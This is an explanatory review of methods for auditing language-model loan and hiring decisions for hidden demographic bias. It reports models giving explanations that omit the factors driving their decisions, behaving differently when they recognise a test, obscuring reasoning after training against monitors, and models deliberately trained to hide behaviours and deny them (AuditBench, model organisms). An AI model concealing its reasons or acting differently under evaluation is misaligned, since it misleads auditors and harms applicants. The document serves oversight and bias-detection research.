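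Nobody has retested Lukk's most striking result, the difference between $121 and $36, in a regulated setting, because Vohra and Ravikiran didn't ask models to divide money. A placebo version of that test would probably do the most to settle the argument. The small advantage for Black applicants in one-at-a-time ratings appears in both studies and is in the same direction as the results for most of the later models in the 14-model audit. It looks more likely to be real than the penalty in rankings.

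Other evidence supports the broader claim that format matters. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten bias tests on the same ten models. Eight detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. The models mostly favoured women when they had to choose between candidates, but tended to follow traditional stereotypes when they wrote freely. A vendor's claim to have the "least biased" model on some test therefore means little for a buyer who will use the model differently.

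### Designing a matched-case test

Larkfield's auditor should first test the format that Larkfield uses, then at least one other. Scores are a useful addition to yes-or-no decisions because they can reveal smaller effects. In one case that Roy and colleagues describe, a model's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when they removed three required qualifications, yet the model shortlisted every version. A name could similarly lower scores without changing any decisions in the test, but the lower score could still lead Larkfield to refuse someone a loan if it later raised its standards.

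The settings have to match as well. Young and Matthews tested 24 model configurations on pain cases, and the share of responses giving the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Results also don't transfer reliably from one domain to another. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) found that models with little bias in one area often had severe bias in others, so a clean hiring audit wouldn't show that Larkfield's loans are free of bias.

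If the system compares applicants side by side, most of the test should be disguised, with a placebo to measure noise. Transparent sets are still useful because a model that treats identical applications unequally has an obvious problem, but auditors learn very little from a tie about how the model treats applicants who differ. The test is easier to disguise if the system reads one application at a time, because the auditor can mix test cases with ordinary ones and avoid sending near-identical files in a row.

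Before the analyst looks at the real results, someone else should plant a disparity in a copy of the data. To plant a 5-point gap in 1,000 pairs, they could change 50 approvals for applicants with Black-sounding names to denials. If the analyst doesn't find the gap, the auditor needs more pairs or a better method.

Finally, the report has to state the smallest gap the test could have detected. For paired decisions, the standard error of the gap is approximately:

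√(b + c) / number of pairs

Multiplying the standard error by 2.8 gives the detection limit, the gap that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% threshold. In the earlier example, 60 of the 1,000 pairs split, so the standard error is about 0.77 points and the detection limit is about 2.2 points. With the stricter threshold for 36 comparisons, the limit rises to about 3.1 points. If 200 pairs had split, the limit at that stricter threshold would be about 5.7 points, and the test would be too weak for an auditor who had promised to investigate any gap above 5 points.

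In the larger of Young and Matthews' two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale. Their smaller study also found no significant difference in decisions about opioids, but it couldn't exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment for opioid decisions than for pain ratings.

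The auditor can use an equivalence test to rule out a gap of a given size, by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies below that size. In the Larkfield example, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 points. The auditor can't claim to have found a gap after correcting for 36 comparisons, but can report that any gap is probably smaller than 5 points. That conclusion applies only to the names in the test, not to anything else in an application that might lead the model to treat people differently.

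## Finding biases that nobody listed in advance

A matched-case test can only find a bias that somebody thought to test for. Larkfield's auditor changed the names on 1,000 applications, but the model also reads a personal statement, and it may be reacting to an applicant's spelling, hobbies or church. The lists in discrimination law don't help much with this because they cover groups of people, while a model responds to details in a file, some of which no statute mentions. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes models that based selection decisions on the shape of people's faces, from which they drew false inferences about trustworthiness and competence.

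Lists of sensitive words have a similar weakness. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) notes that they catch overt discrimination but can miss condescension, or differences in how a text presents people. For example, if Larkfield's refusal letters told men that their debts were too high and told women that they might not have understood the commitment, neither letter would contain a word from the list. The paper's method draws its indicators from the texts themselves rather than from a preset list.

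An auditor can't test every detail by hand, so Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search.

### How the search works

The search looks for unverbalised biases, which have to meet two conditions. Adding or removing the factor must shift the model's decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain. The model must also cite the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped. Black-box access is enough. For loans, the steps are:

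1. Cluster the inputs. Software converts each application into a list of numbers that reflects its content, then sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones. The researchers take three from each group.
2. Propose factors. A language model reads those 30 applications and suggests what might sway a biased human reader. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions, so its suggestions can't come from chance patterns in them.
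3. Write paired variants. For each factor, a model rewrites applications in two versions, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. Another model rates a sample of pairs, and the researchers drop the factor if more than a quarter of the pairs also differ in some other way that could matter.
4. Drop factors that the tested model cites openly. A judge model reads the explanations for unaltered applications and checks whether they use the factor as a reason. It later repeats the check on pairs whose decisions flipped.
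5. Correct for the number of factors. The researchers apply the Bonferroni correction to all the factors that reach the statistical test.
6. Test in stages. The first stage uses 200 applications, and later stages add more. At each stage, McNemar's test checks whether the flips favour one version.

Checking the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant one, so the early stages need stronger evidence:

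required z = final z / √(share of the data used so far)

If the final threshold is a z of 3.4, a factor needs a z of 6.8 to count as significant after a quarter of the data, and about 4.8 after half. The researchers also dropped a factor once its chance of reaching significance fell below 1%. Together, these rules cut the cost by about a third. The whole study cost about $5,000, or $97 for each bias it found.

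The process eliminates most factors. For loans, the first model proposed 256, and removing duplicates and badly isolated factors left 152. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, they dropped 68 of these because Claude routinely cited them. They tested the remaining 84 at a significance threshold of 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006. They dropped another 59 because Claude cited them when its decision flipped, and 22 didn't reach significance, which left three.

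### Known biases and new ones

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models, using 1,336 résumés, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. They found 52 unverbalised biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. The table shows how many models favoured each factor, usually without citing it.

| Factor favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
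| Being female | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Minority race or ethnicity | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Minority religion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fluent Spanish | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proficient English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal writing | 0 | 2 | 0 |

No model favoured men or a racial majority, which fits the pattern for most later models in the 14-model hiring audit. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence. All their résumés were for the same software engineering job, so the results can't show whether women applying for nursing jobs would have the same advantage.

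The language factors are the main new finding. Gemma 3 27B's approval rate was 4.4 percentage points higher for applications written in formal prose. One applicant earning $197,930 wanted to borrow $73,937 for a vacation. The model rejected the casual version, citing the vacation as a serious warning sign, but approved the formal version on the grounds that the applicant's finances outweighed that concern.

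QwQ-32B favoured résumés with fluent Spanish by 4.0 points, although the job didn't require it. To test whether models favour bilingual candidates in general, the researchers tried four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs for each. Spanish helped by 3.5 to 5.0 points in every model. The effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0 points, and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. Arcuschin and colleagues think this suggests an ethnic or cultural association. But Spanish is also more useful than German to most US employers, and none of these results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

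The new factors mostly didn't carry over from one task to another. Formality had no significant effect in hiring. English proficiency had a large one, 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its explanations, so it didn't count as unverbalised. An auditor looking for discrimination should keep openly cited factors like this on a second list for review, because a preference for fluent English can disadvantage people by national origin whether or not the model cites it.

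A single run can also miss biases. In five runs of the loan search on one model, the researchers found a gender bias every time, English proficiency and formal tone four times, and minority ethnicity only twice. Their strict thresholds exclude borderline results, which is a good reason to think there are more biases than they found. They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds for the same reason, but the sizes may well be too high. They estimate that a typical run could reliably detect effects of 4 to 5 points, and the average bias they reported was 3.4. When a test is that weak, the effects that pass it tend to be exaggerated by chance.

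### The loan applicant's religion

Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loan applications when a sentence identified the applicant with a minority religion instead of a majority one, a net change of about 93 decisions over 2,500 applications. The p-value was about 0.0000009, far below the threshold. It implies that roughly 350 decisions changed in total, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 in favour of the majority one. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the changed decisions.

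The model didn't necessarily hide its reason in the other 87.6%. The researchers ran each version only once, at a setting that allows random variation, so many decisions would have flipped anyway. If the 260 flips that cancel out were all noise, the model had no reason to mention religion in them. The flips where it did cite religion, about 43 of 350, could then make up nearly half of the 93 that matter. Even if it had cited religion in all 93, the rate would have been about 27%, and the case would still have passed the 30% test.

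The result for ethnicity is much stronger evidence of omission. Stating a minority ethnicity raised the same model's approval rate by 6.0 percentage points over 1,490 applications. By the same arithmetic, about 150 decisions flipped, 120 to approval and 30 to rejection. The model cited ethnicity in about three of those 150 decisions (1.7%), so nearly all of the net 90 extra approvals came without any mention of it.

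In one pair from that test, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model flagged the income as implausible for a janitor and a possible sign of fraud, and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model described the income as strong and approved the loan. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only one of them. A janitor's six-figure income is worth checking, but the model flagged it only in the application that described him as Caucasian.

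### Why stated reasoning can't clear a system

Bias can also appear when the prompt changes, again without showing up in the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, three leading models of the time favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points.

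Asking the models to reason before answering removed this gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's careers page, an obvious possible cause, left gaps of similar size. The prompts were still only partly realistic because they generally lacked a detailed job description.

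Deleting names wouldn't necessarily have removed the bias. Models also favoured anonymous résumés that listed an alumni group at the historically Black colleges Howard or Morehouse over those that listed one at Georgetown or Emory. Race, rather than a preference for the colleges themselves, probably explains much of this gap. The gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks used separate data, which didn't involve these colleges, to neutralise the difference between Black and white applicants in the models' internal values.

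Where the gaps were significant, keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' justifications. The researchers then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a scenario where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. It cited no demographic factor for any of the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped.

Models can also give inconsistent reasons when nobody has planted a bias. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that when models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning steps was only moderately correlated with bias in the answers, with most correlations below 0.6.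 An explanation that shows no bias is therefore weak evidence that the decision was unbiased.

### What the explanations are still good for

Other researchers argue that imperfect explanations are still worth monitoring. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. Reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes the model's internal computation, and monitorable if an outside reader can use it to detect a particular property of the model's behaviour. To measure monitorability, researchers change something that alters the model's answer, then check whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect the influence of that change.

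There is good evidence for this view. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), despite its title, cites a broad 2025 evaluation by Guan and colleagues that found leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. It also cites work in which monitors caught more cheating on tasks when they read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. (Training a model against such a monitor taught it to obscure its reasoning, so a provider shouldn't do that.)

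Arcuschin and colleagues' results support it too. Of the 99 factors that significantly changed QwQ-32B's loan decisions, the model openly cited 96. A factor counts as openly cited even if the model mentions it in just over 30% of the cases where the decision flipped, so a rejected applicant could still receive an explanation that leaves it out. But an auditor who read a few hundred explanations would have learned about most of the factors that changed the model's decisions.

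Karvonen and Marks suggest that the type of task may explain the difference. A model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, so those steps are more likely to reflect how it reached the answer. It can reject a résumé without writing out steps and still give a plausible justification. If that's right, evidence that a model's written reasoning is reliable in mathematics or coding gives a lender little reason to trust its explanations of loan decisions.

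*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adds that a monitor can fail even when the reasoning is accurate, because the task is too hard for it to judge. It recommends reporting which kind of monitor researchers tested, against what baseline, and how it failed. Larkfield could test its reviewers by mixing in some explanations that openly rely on an applicant's religion and counting how many they catch.

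Auditors who rely on explanations alone can also suspect the wrong model. In the admissions test, Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' minority status in 67.5% of its ordinary explanations and GPT-4.1 in 6.0%, but only GPT-4.1 had a confirmed unverbalised bias, of 2.6 points. A phrase such as "adds diversity value" in an explanation gives an auditor something to investigate, but auditors still have to compare decisions when the explanations contain nothing of the kind.

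### Ambiguous cases and other languages

A wide search can still miss a bias if the test cases leave the model little room for judgement. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models assign emergency calls a priority from 1 (no police needed) to 5 (immediate specialist response). They wrote 15 pairs of calls. In some pairs, one version added a sign that a person was Muslim or described a suspect as Black. In others, someone's gender changed. Each model rated every version 30 times in each of two languages, for a total of 19,800 decisions.

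The average shift was 0.015 priority levels for violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage situation, and 0.207 for ambiguous calls, such as a man loitering near a monument. All 34 shifts of at least half a level came from ambiguous calls. The models rated the violent calls level 4 whoever was involved, so those calls could reveal very little about bias. Loan tests need borderline applicants for the same reason.

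The direction of the bias also varied. In English, a sign that someone was Muslim raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag in a subway station by 0.385 levels but lowered the priority of the call about loitering by 0.233 levels. Averaging the two would hide much of the effect. Describing a suspect as Black lowered the priority of a call from someone who had been followed home. The comparison call gave no racial description, so the test can't show whether "white man" would have had the same effect.

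The average shift was almost the same in English (0.133) and Mandarin (0.128), but this concealed large differences.

| Signal | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |

Because these averages ignore direction, random variation inflates them somewhat. The Mandarin calls also used different street names and institutions, so language may not be the only cause. Even so, if Larkfield accepts applications in Spanish, its auditor shouldn't assume that the English results apply to them.

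### The wording of job adverts

The text a deployer adds can matter as much as the applicant's file. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates with identical qualifications. One set of adverts promised equal opportunity and structured evaluation, while the other described the same jobs with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

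| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |

The biggest gap between groups appeared under the inclusive adverts, where white candidates scored 1.10 to 1.29 points below everyone else. Under the "cultural fit" adverts, Black candidates still scored slightly higher than white ones. The "cultural fit" wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had created, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger drops in non-white candidates' scores as a penalty.

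The results for gender need the same care. Women's average score fell from 7.53 with adverts that stressed cooperation to 6.72 with adverts that used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Men's fell from 7.11 to 6.85. Women therefore scored 0.42 points above men with the cooperative wording and 0.13 below them with the competitive wording.

The experiment stated each candidate's race or gender outright, which real applications often don't, and larger models may behave differently. Still, it shows that testing one wording isn't enough. If Larkfield writes a new advert for its call centre, a finding of no bias with the old one may no longer hold.

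### When a refusal looks like fairness

Some models decline to answer sensitive questions. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found that counting these refusals as fair answers can hide preferences that appear when the model does answer.

In a loan test, the auditor should record "declined to answer" separately from "approve" and "deny", and compare how often it happens in each group. If the model declines to assess 8% of applications that mention a mosque and 1% of those that mention a church, the first group may wait longer for a decision even if the model approves the remaining applications at equal rates. A high refusal rate also leaves fewer decisions to compare. In the police-dispatch audit, refusals and unclear answers made up at most 0.4% of responses for any type of signal, so they could hardly have affected the results.

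### Errors in the automated search

Rewriting an application to change one factor often changes others. In a test of college prestige, for example, the rewriting model replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, so a preference for the Harvard version might reflect the level of the degree rather than prestige. The quality check removed 235 of 556 proposed factors across the three tasks, including 167 of 257 in hiring.

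Age had the same problem, because the versions that made a candidate look older also gave them more experience. None of the sampled pairs passed, so the researchers dropped age from the search. Even if the search found no bias, the system could still discriminate by age. The auditor still needs the legal list and has to write tests by hand for anything the software can't isolate.

The judge model also makes mistakes. It agreed with human reviewers on 84 of 100 explanations, and in most of the disagreements it marked a citation where the reviewers didn't. To test how much this mattered, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain loan applicants and hide the reason. They detected 34 of the 40 planted biases and missed the other six because the judge mistook ordinary financial language for an admission.

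A disclaimer can also defeat the check, because the judge counts a factor as cited even when the model dismisses it, as Grok did when it called an applicant's background "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could write that about religion and favour one religion anyway, and the check would remove religion from the results as openly acknowledged. The auditor should list disclaimed factors separately and test whether they change decisions.

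The search also can't test a factor that the first model never proposes. Larkfield's auditor can add factors suggested by loan officers, complaints and rejected applicants, and test them using the same steps.

Some of the factors it finds are legitimate, so each one needs a further check. Suppose formal writing raises approvals at Larkfield by 4.4 points, and 70% of white applicants write formally, compared with 50% of Black applicants. If the effect is the same for both groups, it adds about 0.9 points to the gap between them (4.4 × 0.20). That is well below the auditor's 5-point trigger, but several small factors could add up. The auditor can check past loans to see whether formal writers repaid more often than other borrowers with similar finances. If they didn't, Larkfield has little reason to let formal writing raise an applicant's chances.

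## Checking whether a model behaves differently when tested

Every test so far assumes that Larkfield's model treats the auditor's files the same way as real applicants' files. If the model can tell them apart, a clean result may show only how it behaves when tested. The auditor has to check separately whether the model can recognise a test, whether it mentions this in its output, and whether recognition changes its decisions. A model might detect that a file is invented and still score it as usual, or it might change its decision without explaining why.

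### Can models recognise a test?

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 chosen to represent real use, such as coding sessions and chats that people had shared. They showed these to 12 models. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange came from a live system or a benchmark. The transcript's score was the share of answers that classified it as a test.

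The study summarises the scores as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Suppose Larkfield's model gives two test files scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two real files scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The test file has the higher score in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

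The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, so later releases may well do better. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one on its own. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the study didn't test.

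A model can have a high AUROC without being right about most individual files. In a side experiment, six models judged real coding sessions and answered "test" about half the time. An auditor who knows that a model labelled 80% of test files as tests can therefore conclude very little without knowing what share of real files it also labelled as tests. The multiple-choice question in the hiring tests had the same problem. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models labelled most placebo prompts as fairness tests.

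Li and colleagues also found two measurement errors in earlier work. The first was using real conversations from a mixture of models. Every judge found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none, and this could change the ranking of the models under test. Having the tested model rewrite the last few messages didn't remove the effect. The second error was choosing five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and putting them to every model, which understated recognition by up to 0.08 for some models.

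Models can also interpret the same clue in opposite ways. One transcript contained a request for a financial spreadsheet and a note that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the grading as a sign of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the request as real because ordinary work gets reviewed too. If Larkfield's prompt includes a notice that compliance staff will check the model's decisions, the auditor should keep that notice in the test files exactly as it appears in real applications.

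### Do models say so?

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activations of six open models with what the models wrote. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations. They then measured how far new prompts moved the activations in either direction along this average difference. At each model's best layer, this measure separated real chats from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7.

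Each model gave 3,000 answers to questions from an honesty test, and a judge model found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal score also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19.

Test questions read differently from ordinary chat, so the internal signal may partly reflect style. These results therefore don't prove that the models recognised every test without saying so. But when a model doesn't mention being tested, an auditor can't treat that as evidence that it believed the file was real.

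Models mention being tested much more often on some material. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), models given requests for harmful help mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses, depending on the model and the set of requests. In one model family, the rate was similar after the first two stages of later training and rose substantially after the third, which used reinforcement learning. A provider's update could therefore change how often Larkfield's model mentions tests even if the loan files stay the same.

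### Does recognition change what they do?

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is in a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones in English and five Indian languages. They added different notes to the prompts and compared refusals with those without a note.

| Note added to the prompt | Change in refusals of harmful requests | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
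|---|---|---|
| We log responses to improve the service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| Our AI safety team reviews logged responses | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| A machine-style tag marking a safety test | +9.0 points | +3.0 points |
| A plain statement that this is a safety test | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

The plain statement raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the increase was significant in 23 of them by McNemar's test. The first note, a useful control, shows that a small part of the effect comes from mentioning any kind of monitoring, or perhaps just from adding a sentence. But telling a model about a test differs from leaving it to notice one, and a faint clue might not change its behavior even if an explicit statement would.

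Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied models that mentioned on their own that they might be being tested. They ran one model, Qwen3-32B, 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. It refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a possible test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it mentioned a possible test of its safety.

Some of that gap arises because the most alarming requests draw both refusals and suspicion of a test. Giving each request equal weight narrows the gap to 38.8% against 73.6%. To check for a causal effect, the researchers inserted short sentences into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. A sentence about testing the model's ability to refuse produced a refusal rate 21.9 percentage points higher than one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. The purpose given for the test affects the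 model's behaviour, so an auditor who records only "mentioned a test" misses the most useful detail, which is what the model took the test to be for.

Other evidence suggests that a model's written remarks about being tested have little effect on its behavior. Feng and colleagues found 5,000 neurons (single values in a model's internal calculations) that behaved differently when the model was discussing a test, and held them at their usual level. Mentions of tests fell to at most 1.4% of responses. In QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely, refusals also fell, even in responses that wouldn't have mentioned a test. The loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals.

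About half of the drop in refusals occurred because the same neurons also directly make the model more likely to refuse. When the researchers preserved that effect, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of tests stayed rare. Earlier experiments in which behaviour changed after awareness was suppressed may therefore have measured two effects at once.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut responses off just before a remark about a test and let the model continue, it made the same kind of remark again 66% of the time. The prompt seems to determine both the model's suspicion and much of its behaviour, and the remark is often just a sign of them. The size of the effect also varies between models. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study of 25 models in which only five had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied.

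### What developers report

Developers' system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing, describe models recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it recognised the scenarios, and the company didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

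By mid-2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more than its predecessors did, and that its internal activations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

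OpenAI calls reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task "metagaming". It warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in what a model writes, which would make a falling rate of mentions hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it against the findings on evaluation awareness.

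Anthropic's statement about modest effects deserves some weight, because the company can compare tests with real use at a scale no outsider can match. But it is a developer's judgement of its own product, and it covers safety behaviour in general. A shift too small to worry Anthropic could still hide a 5-point gap in loan approvals.

### How little of this concerns discrimination

Almost none of this research measured whether recognizing a test changes how a model treats different groups. Garg, Zhuang, Feng and their colleagues all counted refusals of harmful requests. Of the 413 test transcripts in EvalDetectBench, only 21 came from bias tests, of which 11 covered discrimination in decisions and 10 covered Korean social stereotypes.

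The closest evidence is about a different kind of bias. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. Some prompts mentioned that an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause, and others that an estimate below it would. Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that would send the money, and Claude models often did so while claiming to be accurate. Telling models that they were being evaluated reduced the bias in almost all of them. In another task, coding agents gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from more capable models. An instruction to rate fairly removed this bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

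If race bias responds in the same way, an obvious test will understate it. The hiring and charity studies described earlier are consistent with this, since gaps tended to appear once researchers added realistic detail or disguised the comparison. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova and Eremenko (2025) similarly found that giving a model different personas barely changed its scores on a multiple-choice benchmark, but its salary advice showed pronounced bias. All these studies changed the task or context as well as how much the prompt looked like a test, so they can't show that the results differed because the models recognized they were being tested.

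Recognising a test could also make a model look more biased than it is. Many recent models already slightly favour women and minority applicants. A model that recognises a test for racism might favour minority applicants more than usual, and the test would then overstate the gap that real applicants face.

### Can auditors find a behaviour that a model hides?

A bias can escape an audit if the model recognises that it is being tested, or if someone has trained the model to have the bias and deny it. To see how well auditors handle the second case, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, but none was a demographic bias.

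The researchers trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a simpler or a stronger method, so there were four versions of each behaviour. An automated investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It succeeded if any guess was right, and it made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

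With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. The tool used a second model to write many varied openings, had the tested model continue them as plain text outside the chat format, and returned all the results. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, the advantage disappeared, partly because in two thirds of the runs it didn't use the tool at all. The two next-best tools also used a second model to vary the prompts, and reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three need only black-box access, though some commercial services don't let customers prompt a model outside the chat format.

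#### Black-box against white-box tools

The study also tried five white-box tools. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had built the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | White-box tools, compared with chat alone | Best black-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Simpler | 6.7 points better on average | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
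| Example conversations | Simpler | About the same | Modest gain |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better than chat |

More information can make an investigator less effective. One white-box tool pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. The investigator's success rate fell to 22.3% because the models began admitting to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those false confessions. Another tool correctly pointed to programming competitions when the model being investigated cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

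*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) argues the opposite. If a model has a secret goal and always denies it, an outside monitor may find no evidence in its outputs, but its activations might contain some. This argument is persuasive for a goal that hasn't yet affected anything. But a model that discriminates leaves evidence in its decisions even if it denies the bias, and an auditor can find that evidence by counting approvals. The argument for white-box access is stronger if the bias appears only in kinds of files the auditor never submits.

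The AuditBench behaviour most like discrimination was giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator could expose it by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. On the two versions with the simpler training against confession, this succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts for one and 14 of 16 for the other. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the behaviour, and no white-box tool helped. Larkfield's auditor could similarly have the model write some loan applications, look for traits that keep turning up, and test each one with matched cases.

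The 58.0% figure isn't an estimate of how often a real audit would succeed. Ten guesses is generous, and narrow training of this kind can leave traces that a naturally acquired bias wouldn't. But the investigator was a small model that wasn't told what to look for, and a team asking only about race and sex has an easier job. The main results also come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

### Medical models with planted biases

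In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace applied a similar method to demographic bias. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault.) They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or to choose low doses for Asian patients. They also trained each version to give the original answer when the patient detail was absent, so that it would learn to respond to the detail itself.

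An automated auditor ran three investigations of each of the 163 models that had acquired the bias, and a judge rated each conclusion from 1 to 5. The auditor found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. White-box tools again had mixed results: all three tools tested helped the auditor find the race bias, but the honesty tool lowered the score for age by 0.21.

The best predictor of the auditor's success was whether a model mentioned the bias when it reasoned through a case, with a correlation of 0.79. The auditor did badly when the model omitted the real reason, as the loan models in the earlier search often did. It also had an advantage that real auditors lack, because the researchers first showed it ten answers in which the bias was present.

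In the medical study, Wang and colleagues trained the models to choose the demographically biased answer but not to conceal it. AuditBench tested concealment, but not of demographic bias. The closest thing to a test of both is the check on the automated search for unlisted biases, in which the search caught most of the biases that a model had been prompted to hide. Prompted concealment is probably easier to defeat than trained concealment.

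#### Why the construction of a test model matters

Training a model to misbehave can damage it in other ways, and the damage can make an audit look better or worse than it is. Wang and colleagues re-examined models that other researchers had trained to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars by a secret rule. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reasons, because its training had rewarded only one-word answers. An auditor who relied on explanations would fail with this model, but that would not show whether the auditor would also fail with a working model that can explain itself but leaves out the truth.

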